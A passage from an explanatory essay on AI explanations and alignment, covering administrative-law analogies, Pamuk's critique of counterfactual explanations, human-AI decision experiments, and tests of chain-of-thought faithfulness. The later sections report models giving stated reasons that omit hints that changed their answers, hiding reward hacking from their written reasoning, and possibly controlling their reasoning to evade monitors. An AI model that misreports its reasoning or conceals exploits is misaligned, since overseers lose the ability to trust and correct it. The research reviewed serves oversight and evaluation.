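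An inscrutable tool interrupts this exchange. For example, doctors could object to the pneumonia model's asthma term only because they could see it. Strandburg compares setting a tool's criteria to writing a regulation, which officials must justify before applying it to anyone.

She concludes that an organization can explain much about an opaque model, including what it predicts, which data it learned from, how its builders tested it and how staff should use it. It is still hard to anticipate how the model will treat unusual cases, such as the loan applicant whose debt is a hospital bill. Her argument is important for alignment because it concerns explanations that reach the principal while the criteria can still change. A letter to a refused applicant comes after the decision, and the person who set the criteria may never read it.

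### How the law oversees experts

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) argues that American administrative law, which governs public agencies, offers lessons for delegating to AI. Congress delegates decisions to agencies that usually understand their fields better than Congress or the courts do. An agency may also drift from the purpose Congress gave it or come under the influence of the industry it regulates. Delegating to AI raises similar problems, since people may not understand its decisions, and those decisions may depart from human criteria.

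The law keeps agencies in check partly by limiting what Congress can delegate to them. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit if it wants the agency to settle a major question. Since 2024, courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the statutes that define their powers. If an agency could decide what its own mandate meant, it would be like a machine that could rewrite its own objective.

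Courts also review how an agency reached its decision, which they can do without being experts. In a 1983 case that Caputo cites, the Supreme Court considered a safety agency's decision to drop a rule that required airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. The agency had reasoned that manufacturers would mostly install automatic belts that drivers could detach. The court overturned the decision because the agency had not considered an obvious alternative, which was to require airbags alone. The judges could see this omission without working out how many lives airbags would save. Lumbroso's proposed decision records for AI agents, which list options and reasons, would allow a similar check.

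Courts also require agencies to give their true reasons, not justifications invented afterwards, but this is harder to enforce. In 2019, the Supreme Court rejected the US government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the evidence showed that officials had settled on the question first and looked for a reason later. The challengers could show this using emails and testimony from the people involved. An AI system may leave a more complete record than any official, and Caputo suggests that tools for inspecting models could eventually give courts a better guarantee of true reasons than they get from human agencies. That depends on whether the record contains the reasons that produced the decision.

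Caputo applies these lessons to an AI company deciding what level of capability should trigger a full safety evaluation. People would give an AI a clear principle, the AI would propose a threshold with its reasons, and an accountable person would accept or reject it. He describes the analysis as preliminary. Court review works partly because officials expect to face it again and may lose cases, budgets or their jobs. Requiring an AI to give reasons would not by itself create those incentives, which weakens the comparison.

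### Pamuk's objection to individual explanations

The explanation rights in the GDPR and the AI Act belong to individuals who ask about their own cases. In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues that such explanations do not let the public judge a system and may even strengthen its power over people.

She mainly criticizes counterfactual explanations. She imagines a child protection agency whose algorithm rates a family as high risk. The parents learn that they could lower the rating by, for example, keeping the house clean, giving up drinking or moving to another home. Parents who want to keep their child have little choice but to comply, even if the advice makes no sense to them. Showing them how to change the result therefore also gives the state more control over how they live.

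A counterfactual explanation also includes only some of the changes that might reverse a decision, and whoever chooses them influences what the person does next. Such explanations direct her attention to what she should change about herself rather than to whether the rule is right. When people follow the advice, they make the algorithm's predictions more accurate, which makes it harder to argue for reform.

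Disclosing more about the model does not solve the problem, according to Pamuk, because most people cannot interpret the information and would depend on experts, often from the companies that built the system. Even a clear explanation may not help people judge the result. If an algorithm rates a child as high risk because of the parents' zip code and shopping habits, the parents know what caused the rating but not why those facts should justify investigating them.

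Pamuk proposes that governments justify the system as a whole to the public. They would have to explain why they set it up, why it predicts or optimizes one quantity instead of another, how well it does so, and who gains and loses from its use. Citizens could then dispute these choices through ordinary politics. Strandburg wants people inside an organization to give one another a similar explanation, but Pamuk wants officials to give it to the public and answer for it.

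People still need individual explanations, even though Pamuk's objection shows that these are insufficient. CK needed to know why a company had rated her as unable to pay €10 a month, and a public justification of credit scoring would not have told her. Agencies could reduce some of the harm Pamuk describes by giving several counterfactuals and disclosing how they chose them. Comparing individual explanations can also help the public, since a hundred refusals that all depend on the applicant's address may reveal a pattern that no single letter shows.

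The public can't learn from letters explaining individual decisions why officials chose to predict one outcome rather than another. A child protection agency might train its algorithm to predict which families other people will report, because it has records of reports but cannot observe all the harm at home. Even if each family received a faithful explanation of its score, the public would still need to ask whether being reported is an acceptable proxy for being dangerous.

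## Experiments and surveys on whether explanations help people

Laws that grant a right to an explanation are based on the assumption that people can use one. Researchers have tested this in two main ways. Some teach people a task using a machine's explanation and measure how well they then do it on their own. Others give people a machine's advice and measure whether an explanation helps them tell good advice from bad.

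### Michie's ultra-strong test

In 1988, Michie, who had proposed the human window, set three standards for programs that learn. A program meets the weak standard if its performance improves with more data. It meets the strong standard if it also expresses what it has learned in symbols that people can interpret, such as rules. It meets the ultra-strong standard if people who study its explanations also perform the task better than people who study the examples alone. Quinlan's chess tree met the strong standard, but the master who found it opaque probably did not play better after reading it.

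Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, expressed the ultra-strong standard as a difference between two average scores:

explanatory effect = score of people who studied the explanation − score of people who studied alone

Both groups are tested on new cases. For example, suppose two groups of trainee loan officers study the same past applications, and one group also reads an explanation of the lender's formula. Each trainee then predicts the formula's decision on 20 new applicants. If trainees without the explanation average 12 right (60%) and those with it average 15 (75%), the effect is +0.15 and the explanation is beneficial. If readers of a longer explanation average only 10 right (50%), the effect is −0.10 and that explanation is harmful.

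This measures intelligibility without relying on people's reports that they understood. It does not measure alignment, because a trainee could get full marks by learning to refuse people with hospital debts as the formula does. A false explanation, like the medical students' story of bacteria eating glucose, can also pass the test.

### The Island Game

Ai and colleagues first tested explanations of how to win at noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) on university students, German school pupils and online workers. They found no consistent effect, partly because many of the adults already played well. They then disguised the game as the Island Game, in which two players take turns claiming one of nine territories spread over three islands. A player wins by holding every territory on one island or three territories with the same resource. Each winning set corresponds to a line in noughts and crosses.

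A program learned rules for winning from positions one, two or three moves from victory. The rules refer to pairs, meaning two of a player's pieces in a line whose third place is empty. The main comparison involved 58 online workers with middling scores on a first test of 15 positions. During training, 29 of them saw only which of two moves was correct, while the other 29 also saw text and pictures based on the program's rules. Everyone then took a second test of the same positions, rotated and flipped.

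| Moves needed to win | Strategy in the explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One | Complete a line | No difference between the groups |
| Two | Make two pairs while the opponent has none, since the opponent can block only one | The group with explanations did better (p = 0.028) |
| Three | Make a pair that the opponent has to block, then reach a position that wins in two | The group with explanations got worse (p = 0.005) |

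A p-value of 0.028 means that a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if the explanations had no effect.

Ai and colleagues account for this pattern with what they call a cognitive window, which has two limits. An explanation does harm if it is too complex to take in, because people then learn only part of it. It brings no benefit if applying it takes as much mental effort as solving the problem from the basic rules. Most people can see a move that wins immediately, so explaining it saves them no effort. Counting pairs takes much less effort than imagining every reply two moves ahead. The three-move strategy would also save effort, but describing it takes more statements than people could absorb.

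They measure complexity by the number of possible sets of rules among which a learner has to find the right one:

number of possibilities = mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

Here n is the number of clauses (separate statements) in the rules, m is the number of patterns a clause can follow, p is the number of basic concepts, and j is the largest number of conditions in a clause. In the Island Game, m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so the formula simplifies to 32ⁿ. Ai and colleagues estimated from players' written descriptions of their strategies that the online workers could manage two clauses and a separate group of students could manage four. Two clauses give 1,024 possibilities, and four give about a million. The three-move strategy has seven clauses, which give about 34 billion.

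The window fits these results, but Ai and colleagues estimated its upper limit from answers given in the same experiment, and a theory with two adjustable limits can easily fit three levels of difficulty. The harm is more informative, because people played worse after reading a correct explanation. None of their 86 written answers about three-move positions met the researchers' standard for a good description of the strategy.

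### Teaching one part at a time

A teacher can divide a strategy that is too long to absorb at once. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught people to arrange fruits by weight using a balance scale. Some participants learned to merge two sorted rows into one, a step in an efficient sorting method, before learning to sort. Others learned to sort first. About half of each group received explanations of merging.

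The researchers recruited 124 people and analyzed the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were close to average. Those who learned merging first sorted significantly better (p = 0.001), but the explanations had no significant effect on scores for merging or sorting. The explanations may have changed how people approached the task. Among those who learned merging first, people given explanations moved towards a method resembling quick sort, while those without them moved towards merge sort. Each group had only about 20 people, so the evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence that lesson order affected scores.

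### Explanations that language models rated highly

Experts had to adapt the explanations in these experiments to each new subject. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this work with language models. The task was to find a fault in an electrical circuit using as few tests as possible, which means choosing the test that splits the possible faults most evenly. With eight equally likely faults, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information, while one that splits them one and seven gives about 0.54 bits on average.

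A program learned this strategy as a set of rules. Language models translated the rules into plain English, and three models, DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, scored the results. They rated the new explanations above the handmade ones from the Island Game and the sorting experiment, which they scored as less accessible and educational. The researchers checked the top-scoring explanations before using them and rejected some that made the serious error of ignoring the circuit's structure.

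They then recruited 150 people online and analyzed the results of 144. Of these, 40 studied alone, 62 read explanations from the language models, and 42 read short explanations by experts. The final test had 15 problems, five each on circuits, blocked water pipes and searching for a number in an ordered list. The same strategy works for all three, so the test also measured whether people could apply it to a new subject.

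The preregistered analysis found no significant difference between the groups in any subject (p = 0.32 for circuits, 0.85 for pipes and 0.41 for lists). Neither kind of explanation passed the ultra-strong test.

The experts' explanations did better in a later, exploratory analysis. Among the 56 people who had done well on their first problem, those who read the experts' explanations scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than those who studied alone (d = 1.08) or read the language models' explanations (d = 0.97). These effects are large, but the groups were small. To find a comparable advantage in the other two subjects, the researchers had to divide people further by reading time and, for pipes, count only the difficult problems. Differences found this way often fail to replicate.

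The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the language models' explanations, and newer models may write better ones. Still, it gives a reason not to use a model's rating to measure how well an explanation teaches. The judges gave higher ratings for detail and structure, while the experts' explanations were brief and focused on the rule for choosing a test.

### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad

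A loan officer can use a score without being able to calculate it, but she has to know when to overrule it. Many early studies found that people made more accurate decisions when a machine explained its advice, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a flaw in this evidence. In the studies they reviewed, the machine was usually much more accurate than the people. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the machine's help, while the machine alone managed 87%. Anything that persuaded people to follow the machine more often would have raised their accuracy, whether or not it helped them spot its mistakes.

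Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the machine was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the machine's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation. This was a short argument written by an expert for the logic questions, and highlighting of the most influential words for the reviews. About 100 people completed the task in each condition.

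On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the machine 84%, but people who saw the machine's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time. Adding an explanation made no significant difference (88%), and explanations brought no significant gain on the other tasks either.

On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the machine's recommended answer tended to make people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects can easily cancel out. If the machine is right on 84 of 100 reviews, an explanation that makes people accept 2% more of its correct recommendations adds about 1.7 correct decisions. If it also makes them accept 10% more of the wrong ones, it adds 1.6 mistakes. Average accuracy then hardly changes, although people catch fewer of the machine's errors.

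Book reviews were an exception, since people caught more errors with explanations than without. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the machine's mistakes on book reviews were obvious to most people, who then learned to trust it less. They also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the machine's confidence was low. This made people less likely to agree with doubtful recommendations but did not significantly improve their final decisions. A person who doubts a recommendation still has to work out the right answer.

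### Showing similar cases

Most of these explanations listed the features of a case that had influenced the machine. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared this approach with showing two similar cases from the machine's training data, each with the machine's prediction and the correct answer. They asked 26 people to think aloud while predicting someone's income from a profile or classifying a short biography.

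The feature-based explanations did not improve people's decisions and led people to accept more wrong predictions. With similar cases, people accepted fewer wrong predictions, and together with the machine they did better than either alone. Their comments suggest that they overruled the machine when they had a strong view of the answer, thought it had relied on the wrong features, or saw signs that it was unreliable on this kind of case. A similar case that the machine had got wrong was one such sign, which may explain why these cases helped.

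A lender could do the same by showing staff two past applicants similar to the current one, with the machine's forecast for each and whether they repaid. Staff would then learn about borrowers as well as about the machine. This may be the main reason similar cases helped. If so, the benefit came from extra evidence rather than from explaining how the machine decides.

The result needs confirmation. Most of the 26 participants had experience with machine learning, and Chen and colleagues call their numerical analysis exploratory. They also cite an earlier experiment in which example-based explanations worked less well than feature-based ones.

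### Sources and contradictions in language models' answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger, preregistered experiment with 308 US adults. Participants answered difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. Theta's answers varied in whether they were correct, included an explanation, and included links to sources, and each participant saw every combination. The researchers produced the explanations by telling ChatGPT which answer to defend and asking it why that answer was correct, so the explanations didn't show how Theta reached an answer.

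The table gives the share of Theta's answers that people accepted. The last two columns are estimates, based on these shares, of how often people would be right overall with a less accurate model and with a more accurate one, if they behaved the same way with both.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | People's accuracy if the model is right 50% of the time | People's accuracy if the model is right 90% of the time |
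|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Kim and colleagues chose questions on which intuition misleads, so people shown only an answer accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources were the only addition that made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

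The best choice still depends on the model's accuracy. When the model is right half the time, sources alone give the highest accuracy. When it is right nine times in ten, explanations are worth having even though they make people accept more of its errors, because it makes so few. A designer who looked only at average accuracy would add explanations, but a principal who worries about rare, serious mistakes might not.

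Sources helped even though people clicked on them only about a quarter of the time. The sources in the experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but language models sometimes cite sources that do not exist or do not support the answer. Several participants said that just seeing links made an answer more credible, so bad sources could mislead people who never open them.

People also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or there was no explanation. In one contradictory explanation, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and the researchers had not planned them, so something else about those three questions might explain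 why people accepted the answers less often.

A contradiction is useful partly because it is easy to notice. Chen and colleagues describe research by Vasconcelos and colleagues that found people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against deferring to the machine. The second limit of the cognitive window is similar, in that an explanation helps only if using it takes less effort than doing without it. Many explanations of a machine's advice fail this test because a reader would have to solve the problem to check them.

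### Reviews of human-AI teams

Results from single experiments depend heavily on the task, so it helps to pool them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with a machine's help performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the machine alone, whichever was better. Neither explaining the machine's output nor showing its confidence made a significant difference to either comparison.

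What mattered more was who was better at the task to begin with. When people were better than the machine, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the machine was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, in which the machine was equally accurate on both:

| Task | People alone | Machine alone | People with the machine |
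|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest this is because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, human supervision works worst where delegation is most tempting, because a person who is much less accurate than a machine will also struggle to notice its mistakes.

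Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyze newer experiments, covering 1,955 results from 420 papers as of October 2026. Few of these papers had been in the earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included AI working alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations.

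In the new review, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone (p = 0.002). This differs from the 2024 finding but may not contradict it. People improve on their own performance whenever they follow a machine that is better than they are, so explanations would produce this result if they simply made people more willing to follow the machine. Vaccaro and colleagues do not report a similar benefit in the stricter comparison with whichever performs better alone, the person or the machine. They also warn that this part of the analysis is exploratory, that they did not correct for testing many factors, and that experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways.

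The automated method adds some uncertainty, because the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger benefits, which can be a sign that unsuccessful ones went unpublished. Still, the newest evidence gives little reason to think that explanations have become a reliable way to help people catch a machine's errors.

Dividing the work between people and AI may be more promising. In the 2026 review, combinations did better when each handled different parts of a task. A lender could have a machine estimate the chance of repayment and a person decide which debts to forgive, instead of asking her to approve or reject a finished score. This would also leave the choice of criteria to the person whose criteria are meant to govern the decision.

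### What people say they want

People may want an explanation even if it does not improve their decisions. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many people want machines to reason as they themselves would with enough time and information, and to report that reasoning truthfully. They surveyed 150 people in the United States about three imaginary kinds of AI. The first could not explain how it reached its decisions. The second explained its reasoning accurately, but that reasoning might feel foreign. The third also explained its reasoning accurately, and its designers had made it reason like a thoughtful, informed person.

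Participants were told to assume that all three were equally accurate. A statistically significant majority preferred human-like reasoning in 5 of 16 areas, including advice on moral dilemmas, medical resource allocation, bail decisions and military targeting. Some participants preferred the AI with foreign reasoning for fixing software, analyzing investment risk and detecting credit card fraud, and many had no preference when the task was predicting the weather or scheduling meetings.

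Keswani and colleagues asked in more detail about self-driving cars and the allocation of donated kidneys. Over a quarter of participants thought it essential that the AI decide as they would, and another quarter thought this very desirable. More than half rated truthful explanations, easily understood explanations, and a way to adjust the AI's reasoning as essential or very desirable.

Participants ranked six versions of the AI and put one with human-like reasoning that they could understand and modify first. They ranked the same AI without the ability to modify it second, ahead of an AI with foreign reasoning that they could understand and modify. This order is risky for a principal whose criteria may change, because an AI that reasons as she does today but cannot be modified will become misaligned when she changes her mind. She could at least correct a modifiable AI with foreign reasoning.

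The wording probably influenced the answers, since "thoughtful" and "informed" are compliments and "foreign" is not. People might have answered differently if the human-like AI had been described as sharing ordinary human biases. The survey also assumed equal accuracy, which removes the trade-off that people usually face. It is good evidence that some people care how a machine reasons and not only how often it is right, but it does not show how much accuracy they would give up for the kind of reasoning they prefer.

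Satisfying a preference for familiar reasoning takes more than making a model readable. Researchers often model people's decisions as weighted sums like the loan score, but Keswani and colleagues point to interviews in which many people described using rules with thresholds. A loan officer who refuses everyone with debts above a certain level could easily understand the loan score and still not recognize it as her own way of deciding.

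### When people like an explanation that doesn't help them

Several of the experiments recorded people's opinions as well as their performance, and the two often diverged. In Bansal and colleagues' study, participants judged beer reviews with a machine's assistance. Of those who saw only its recommendation and confidence, 57% said the assistance was useful. Of those who also saw expert explanations that adapted to the machine's confidence, 70% said so, but their decisions were not significantly better.

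Kim and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well Theta justified its answers. For answers without sources, adding an explanation raised the average rating to 5.5 whether the answer was right or wrong, from 2.6 for right answers and 2.8 for wrong ones. Explanations also reduced the share of people who would have asked a follow-up question about a wrong answer from 65% to 28%, though such a question might have exposed the error.

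Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures that made people think harder, for example by slowing them down, improved their reliance on the machine but made the experience less pleasant. A company that chose explanations by customer satisfaction would probably reject such measures. It would be using satisfaction as a proxy for understanding, and would therefore favor explanations that persuade people over those that inform them.

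People's wishes still matter. A patient may reasonably want to know why she did not receive a kidney even if she can do nothing about it, and Lazar's argument that the powerful owe the public an explanation does not depend on whether explanations improve anyone's performance. But a survey in which people say they want explanations cannot show that explanations will help them supervise a machine. Keswani and colleagues cite a finding that researchers have tested fewer than 1% of methods for explaining AI to see whether people understand the results.

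### Short tasks with known answers

Most participants in these experiments were not specialists and used the machine only briefly. Bansal and colleagues' participants spent about 13 minutes judging reviews, and half of Kim and colleagues' participants finished within about 15 minutes. A pathologist who used PEIRS for months had time to learn where it went wrong and a professional reason to do so. In the 2026 review, online crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants did, so experiments that rely on them may underestimate what specialists could gain.

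Experience may also affect how people use advice. Chen and colleagues describe a study of child welfare workers in which less experienced staff followed an algorithm's risk scores more closely, while senior staff did more of their own checking. But long use can make people less careful, as it did at the Dutch steel mill. A 15-minute experiment cannot show whether people will become more or less careful with experience.

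These experiments are also limited in what they can show about alignment. To measure whether people rely on a machine appropriately, researchers need tasks with known right answers, such as judging reviews or checking facts. A person who overrules the machine because it uses the wrong criteria can then appear to be making a mistake. For example, a doctor who rejected the pneumonia model's low risk scores for patients with asthma would have been scored as less accurate against the hospital's records.

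An experiment on alignment would have to start from the principal's criteria instead. Researchers could ask loan officers how they would treat debts caused by illness, then give them a score that ignores the cause of a debt. Some officers would see only the score, while others would also see a table of how much each factor contributed to it or a few similar cases. The researchers would then count how many officers in each group noticed that the score left out the cause of the debt.

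## Tests of whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

In such an experiment, the table of contributions would be accurate because it comes from the formula. If a language model had instead refused the applicants and written its own explanation, an officer who read the explanation carefully might learn reasons that had played no part in the decision.

A language model computes by passing long lists of numbers, called activations, through many layers, and it writes one word or part of a word at a time. Each word of its chain of thought becomes an input to what follows, so the answer can depend on the written steps. But the answer may already be fixed before the model writes the first step, in which case the steps only have to look right. Researchers can easily get a model to write such steps. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), for example, gave models the correct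 answer and asked for clear, convincing reasoning that led to it.

Training can have a similar effect. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that when a user asks an ordinary model to think aloud, its reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as anything else it writes. Reasoning models differ because developers explicitly train them to work through a problem in writing before they answer.

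### A planted hint

In the most common test, researchers add a hint that changes the model's answer, then check whether the model mentions the hint. Suppose a lender gives a model the loan-score rule (3 × repayment record + 2 × income stability − 4 × debt) and asks which of four applicants scores highest.

| Applicant | Repayment record | Income stability | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 1 | 14 |
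| B | 3 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 1 | 8 |

The model correctly answers A. The tester then asks again, adding the sentence "The branch manager thinks the answer is C." The model now answers C and explains that repayment record adds the most per point and that C has the best record. Both statements are true, but C has the lowest score, and the explanation doesn't mention the manager's opinion.

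A single switch proves little, because a model's answers can vary from one run to the next. The tester therefore uses many items and calculates:

acknowledgment rate = switches that the model attributes to the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

If the model switches to the hinted answer on 40 of 100 items and credits the manager on 6 of those 40, the rate is 15%. The other 60 items don't count, because the hint had no visible effect on them. If the model switches to that answer on 5 of the 100 items when the tester repeats the question without a hint, then about 5 of the 40 switches were probably due to chance, and the rate for the other 35 could be as high as 6 in 35, or 17%.

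*CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a random guess will rarely match the hint. It also keeps only questions the model answers correctly without a hint, then hints at a wrong answer.

Testers usually ask a second language model to judge whether the explanation presents the hint as an influence. Searching for the word "manager" is not enough, because a model might mention the manager's opinion and still claim to have reached C independently. These judges make mistakes. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), the judge agreed with the researchers' own annotations 80% of the time.

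### What the hint tests found

Turpin and colleagues established a test of whether language models mention the hints that influence their answers in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). For one hint, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the correct answer was always A. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 then favored A on new questions and wrote reasoning to support it, without mentioning the pattern. Across 13 kinds of task, the hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.

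Anthropic tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%, and in many settings the rate was below 20%. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), Anthropic also found that training models to get answers right made their reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon stopped. When models learned to exploit flaws in the scoring, they generally didn't mention this in their reasoning, although nobody had trained them to hide it. Anthropic concluded that reading a model's reasoning can reveal bad behavior but can't rule it out.

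Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argued that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy understanding of a model. Keswani and colleagues conclude from this that when some developers align models by training them on a list of principles, which the models then cite in their explanations, nobody can reliably verify that the principles influenced a decision. A lender might read in every file that the model had allowed for debts caused by illness and still not know whether it had.

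Newer models show much the same pattern. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) covers more than 9,000 test cases and 11 models. The models rarely mentioned hints unprompted but admitted noticing them when asked directly, which suggests that they noticed the hints and left them out. But a direct question can also lead a model to say it noticed a hint when it didn't, and when the researchers required models to report hints, the models reported some that did not exist.

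The acknowledgment rate also depends on the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) found that faithfulness varies with where and how a cue about someone's preference reaches the model. A rate of 25% therefore describes a model's response to a particular set of hints, not a fixed property of the model.

### Leaving something out

Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test does not distinguish false explanations from incomplete ones. No short explanation can describe everything that happens in a network with billions of parameters.

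They first repeated the test on three small models, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. The hints gave a Stanford professor's opinion, put the answer in the question's metadata, or marked it with black squares. In every setting, the models failed to acknowledge the hint in at least 80% of the cases where they switched answers. They then applied two other tests to the explanations that had failed the first.

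The first type of test involves editing the model's reasoning to see whether its answer changes. Lanham and colleagues introduced several such tests in 2023 and found that models varied widely in how much their answers depended on the written steps, with larger models often depending on them less. Zaman and Srivastava replaced the entire chain of thought with three dots. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning made no difference to it. The answer changed for more than 20% of the explanations in many settings, and for 60% in one.

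The second test alters the model's parameters to make it "forget" one step of its reasoning, then checks whether its answer changes. By this test, at least half of the testable explanations from Llama-3.2-3B were faithful. But the standard is lenient for long explanations, since one with ten steps passes if any one of them affects the answer.

An explanation can pass both of these tests and still omit the hint. In the loan example, the manager's opinion might lead the model to write about repayment records, and those sentences might then lead it to C. Removing those sentences would change the answer, so they did contribute to it. Zaman and Srivastava found evidence that part of a hint's effect on the answer passed through the written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

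They also asked each model for many explanations of the same answer, to see whether at least one would mention the hint. If a model produces n explanations and c of them acknowledge the hint, the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one of those is:

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 20 explanations acknowledge the hint, one explanation has a 10% chance of doing so, while a selection of ten has a 76% chance of including at least one. With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 90% for selections of 16, though the other two models stayed below 50%. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness was incompleteness. For the metadata and black-square hints, asking for more explanations hardly helped.

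The 90% figure is less reassuring for someone who reads only one explanation. If each explanation had just a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, whatever the question, a set of 16 would still include at least one mention about 90% of the time.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't make the rest of an explanation false, but how much it matters depends on what the reader needs to know. The lender's criteria don't include the manager's opinion, so the explanation left out the reason that would have shown the lender that the model was using the wrong criteria.

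### Predicting the model's behavior on altered cases

A hint test can detect only influences the tester thought to plant. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test that avoids this limitation and resembles Lumbroso's reconstruction test. The tester changes the factors the reasoning presents as decisive and checks whether the model responds as the reasoning implies.

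In the loan example, the model credited C's repayment record. The tester could lower that record from 5 to 1 and leave the manager's opinion unchanged. If the model still answers C, the record was not decisive. If it changes its answer, this supports the explanation only weakly, because C's score would now be −5, and a model might reject such a weak applicant whatever its original reason for choosing C.

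A better test uses a case where the explanation makes a more surprising prediction. If the model picks whoever has the best repayment record, it should answer C when the hint is absent. It answered A, so its answer to the original question already refutes the explanation.

| Test | What the tester changes | Sign of a problem | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | Adds an influence to the question | The answer changes, but the explanation omits the influence | Influences that nobody planted |
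| Edited reasoning | Removes or corrupts the written steps | The answer stays the same | Whether something unstated shaped the steps |
| Altered cases | Changes the factors that the explanation calls decisive | The model does not behave as the explanation implies | Cases that nobody tried |

A model that passes has given faithful explanations on the cases tested, by the standard of that test. If it passes on 100 cases chosen at random from a lender's files, it could still fail on up to about 3% of similar files (with 95% confidence). The failure rate could be much higher on kinds of files the sample didn't include, such as those from a recession. It could also change when the developer updates the model.

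### When a task requires written reasoning

The hints in most of these tests are easy to use. A model can follow "the manager thinks the answer is C" without working anything out. Suppose the hint were instead that the answer's place in the alphabet is the remainder when 7,519 is divided by 4. The remainder is 3, so this hint also points to C. A model that couldn't do the division silently would have to write it out, and anyone reading its reasoning would see where the answer came from.

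The main reply to the pessimistic results is that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that Emmons and colleagues and the evaluation organization METR both found this in 2025. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into a model's reasoning to see whether they affect what follows, and finds that task difficulty affects how much the written steps matter. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes similar evidence that answers depended more on the written steps when problems required more computation and when models had been tuned for reasoning. Larger models without such tuning often bypassed their own steps.

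Written reasoning can also be useful without being complete, because a supervisor can catch misconduct if the text includes enough of the model's reasoning to reveal it. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read a model's reasoning do better in practical settings than those that see only its actions, and that longer reasoning usually reveals more. But length is not always a good sign. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites work by Boppana and colleagues in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer.

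The reply is weaker for many everyday decisions. A model may need to write out its steps to find a fault in a large program, but it can probably refuse a loan without writing anything. If so, its explanation of the refusal serves little purpose beyond looking plausible.

### Reasoning that models do not write down

The range of tasks that require written reasoning is also shrinking. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, studies how well models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how far they can control what their written reasoning looks like. Both abilities could make models harder to monitor.

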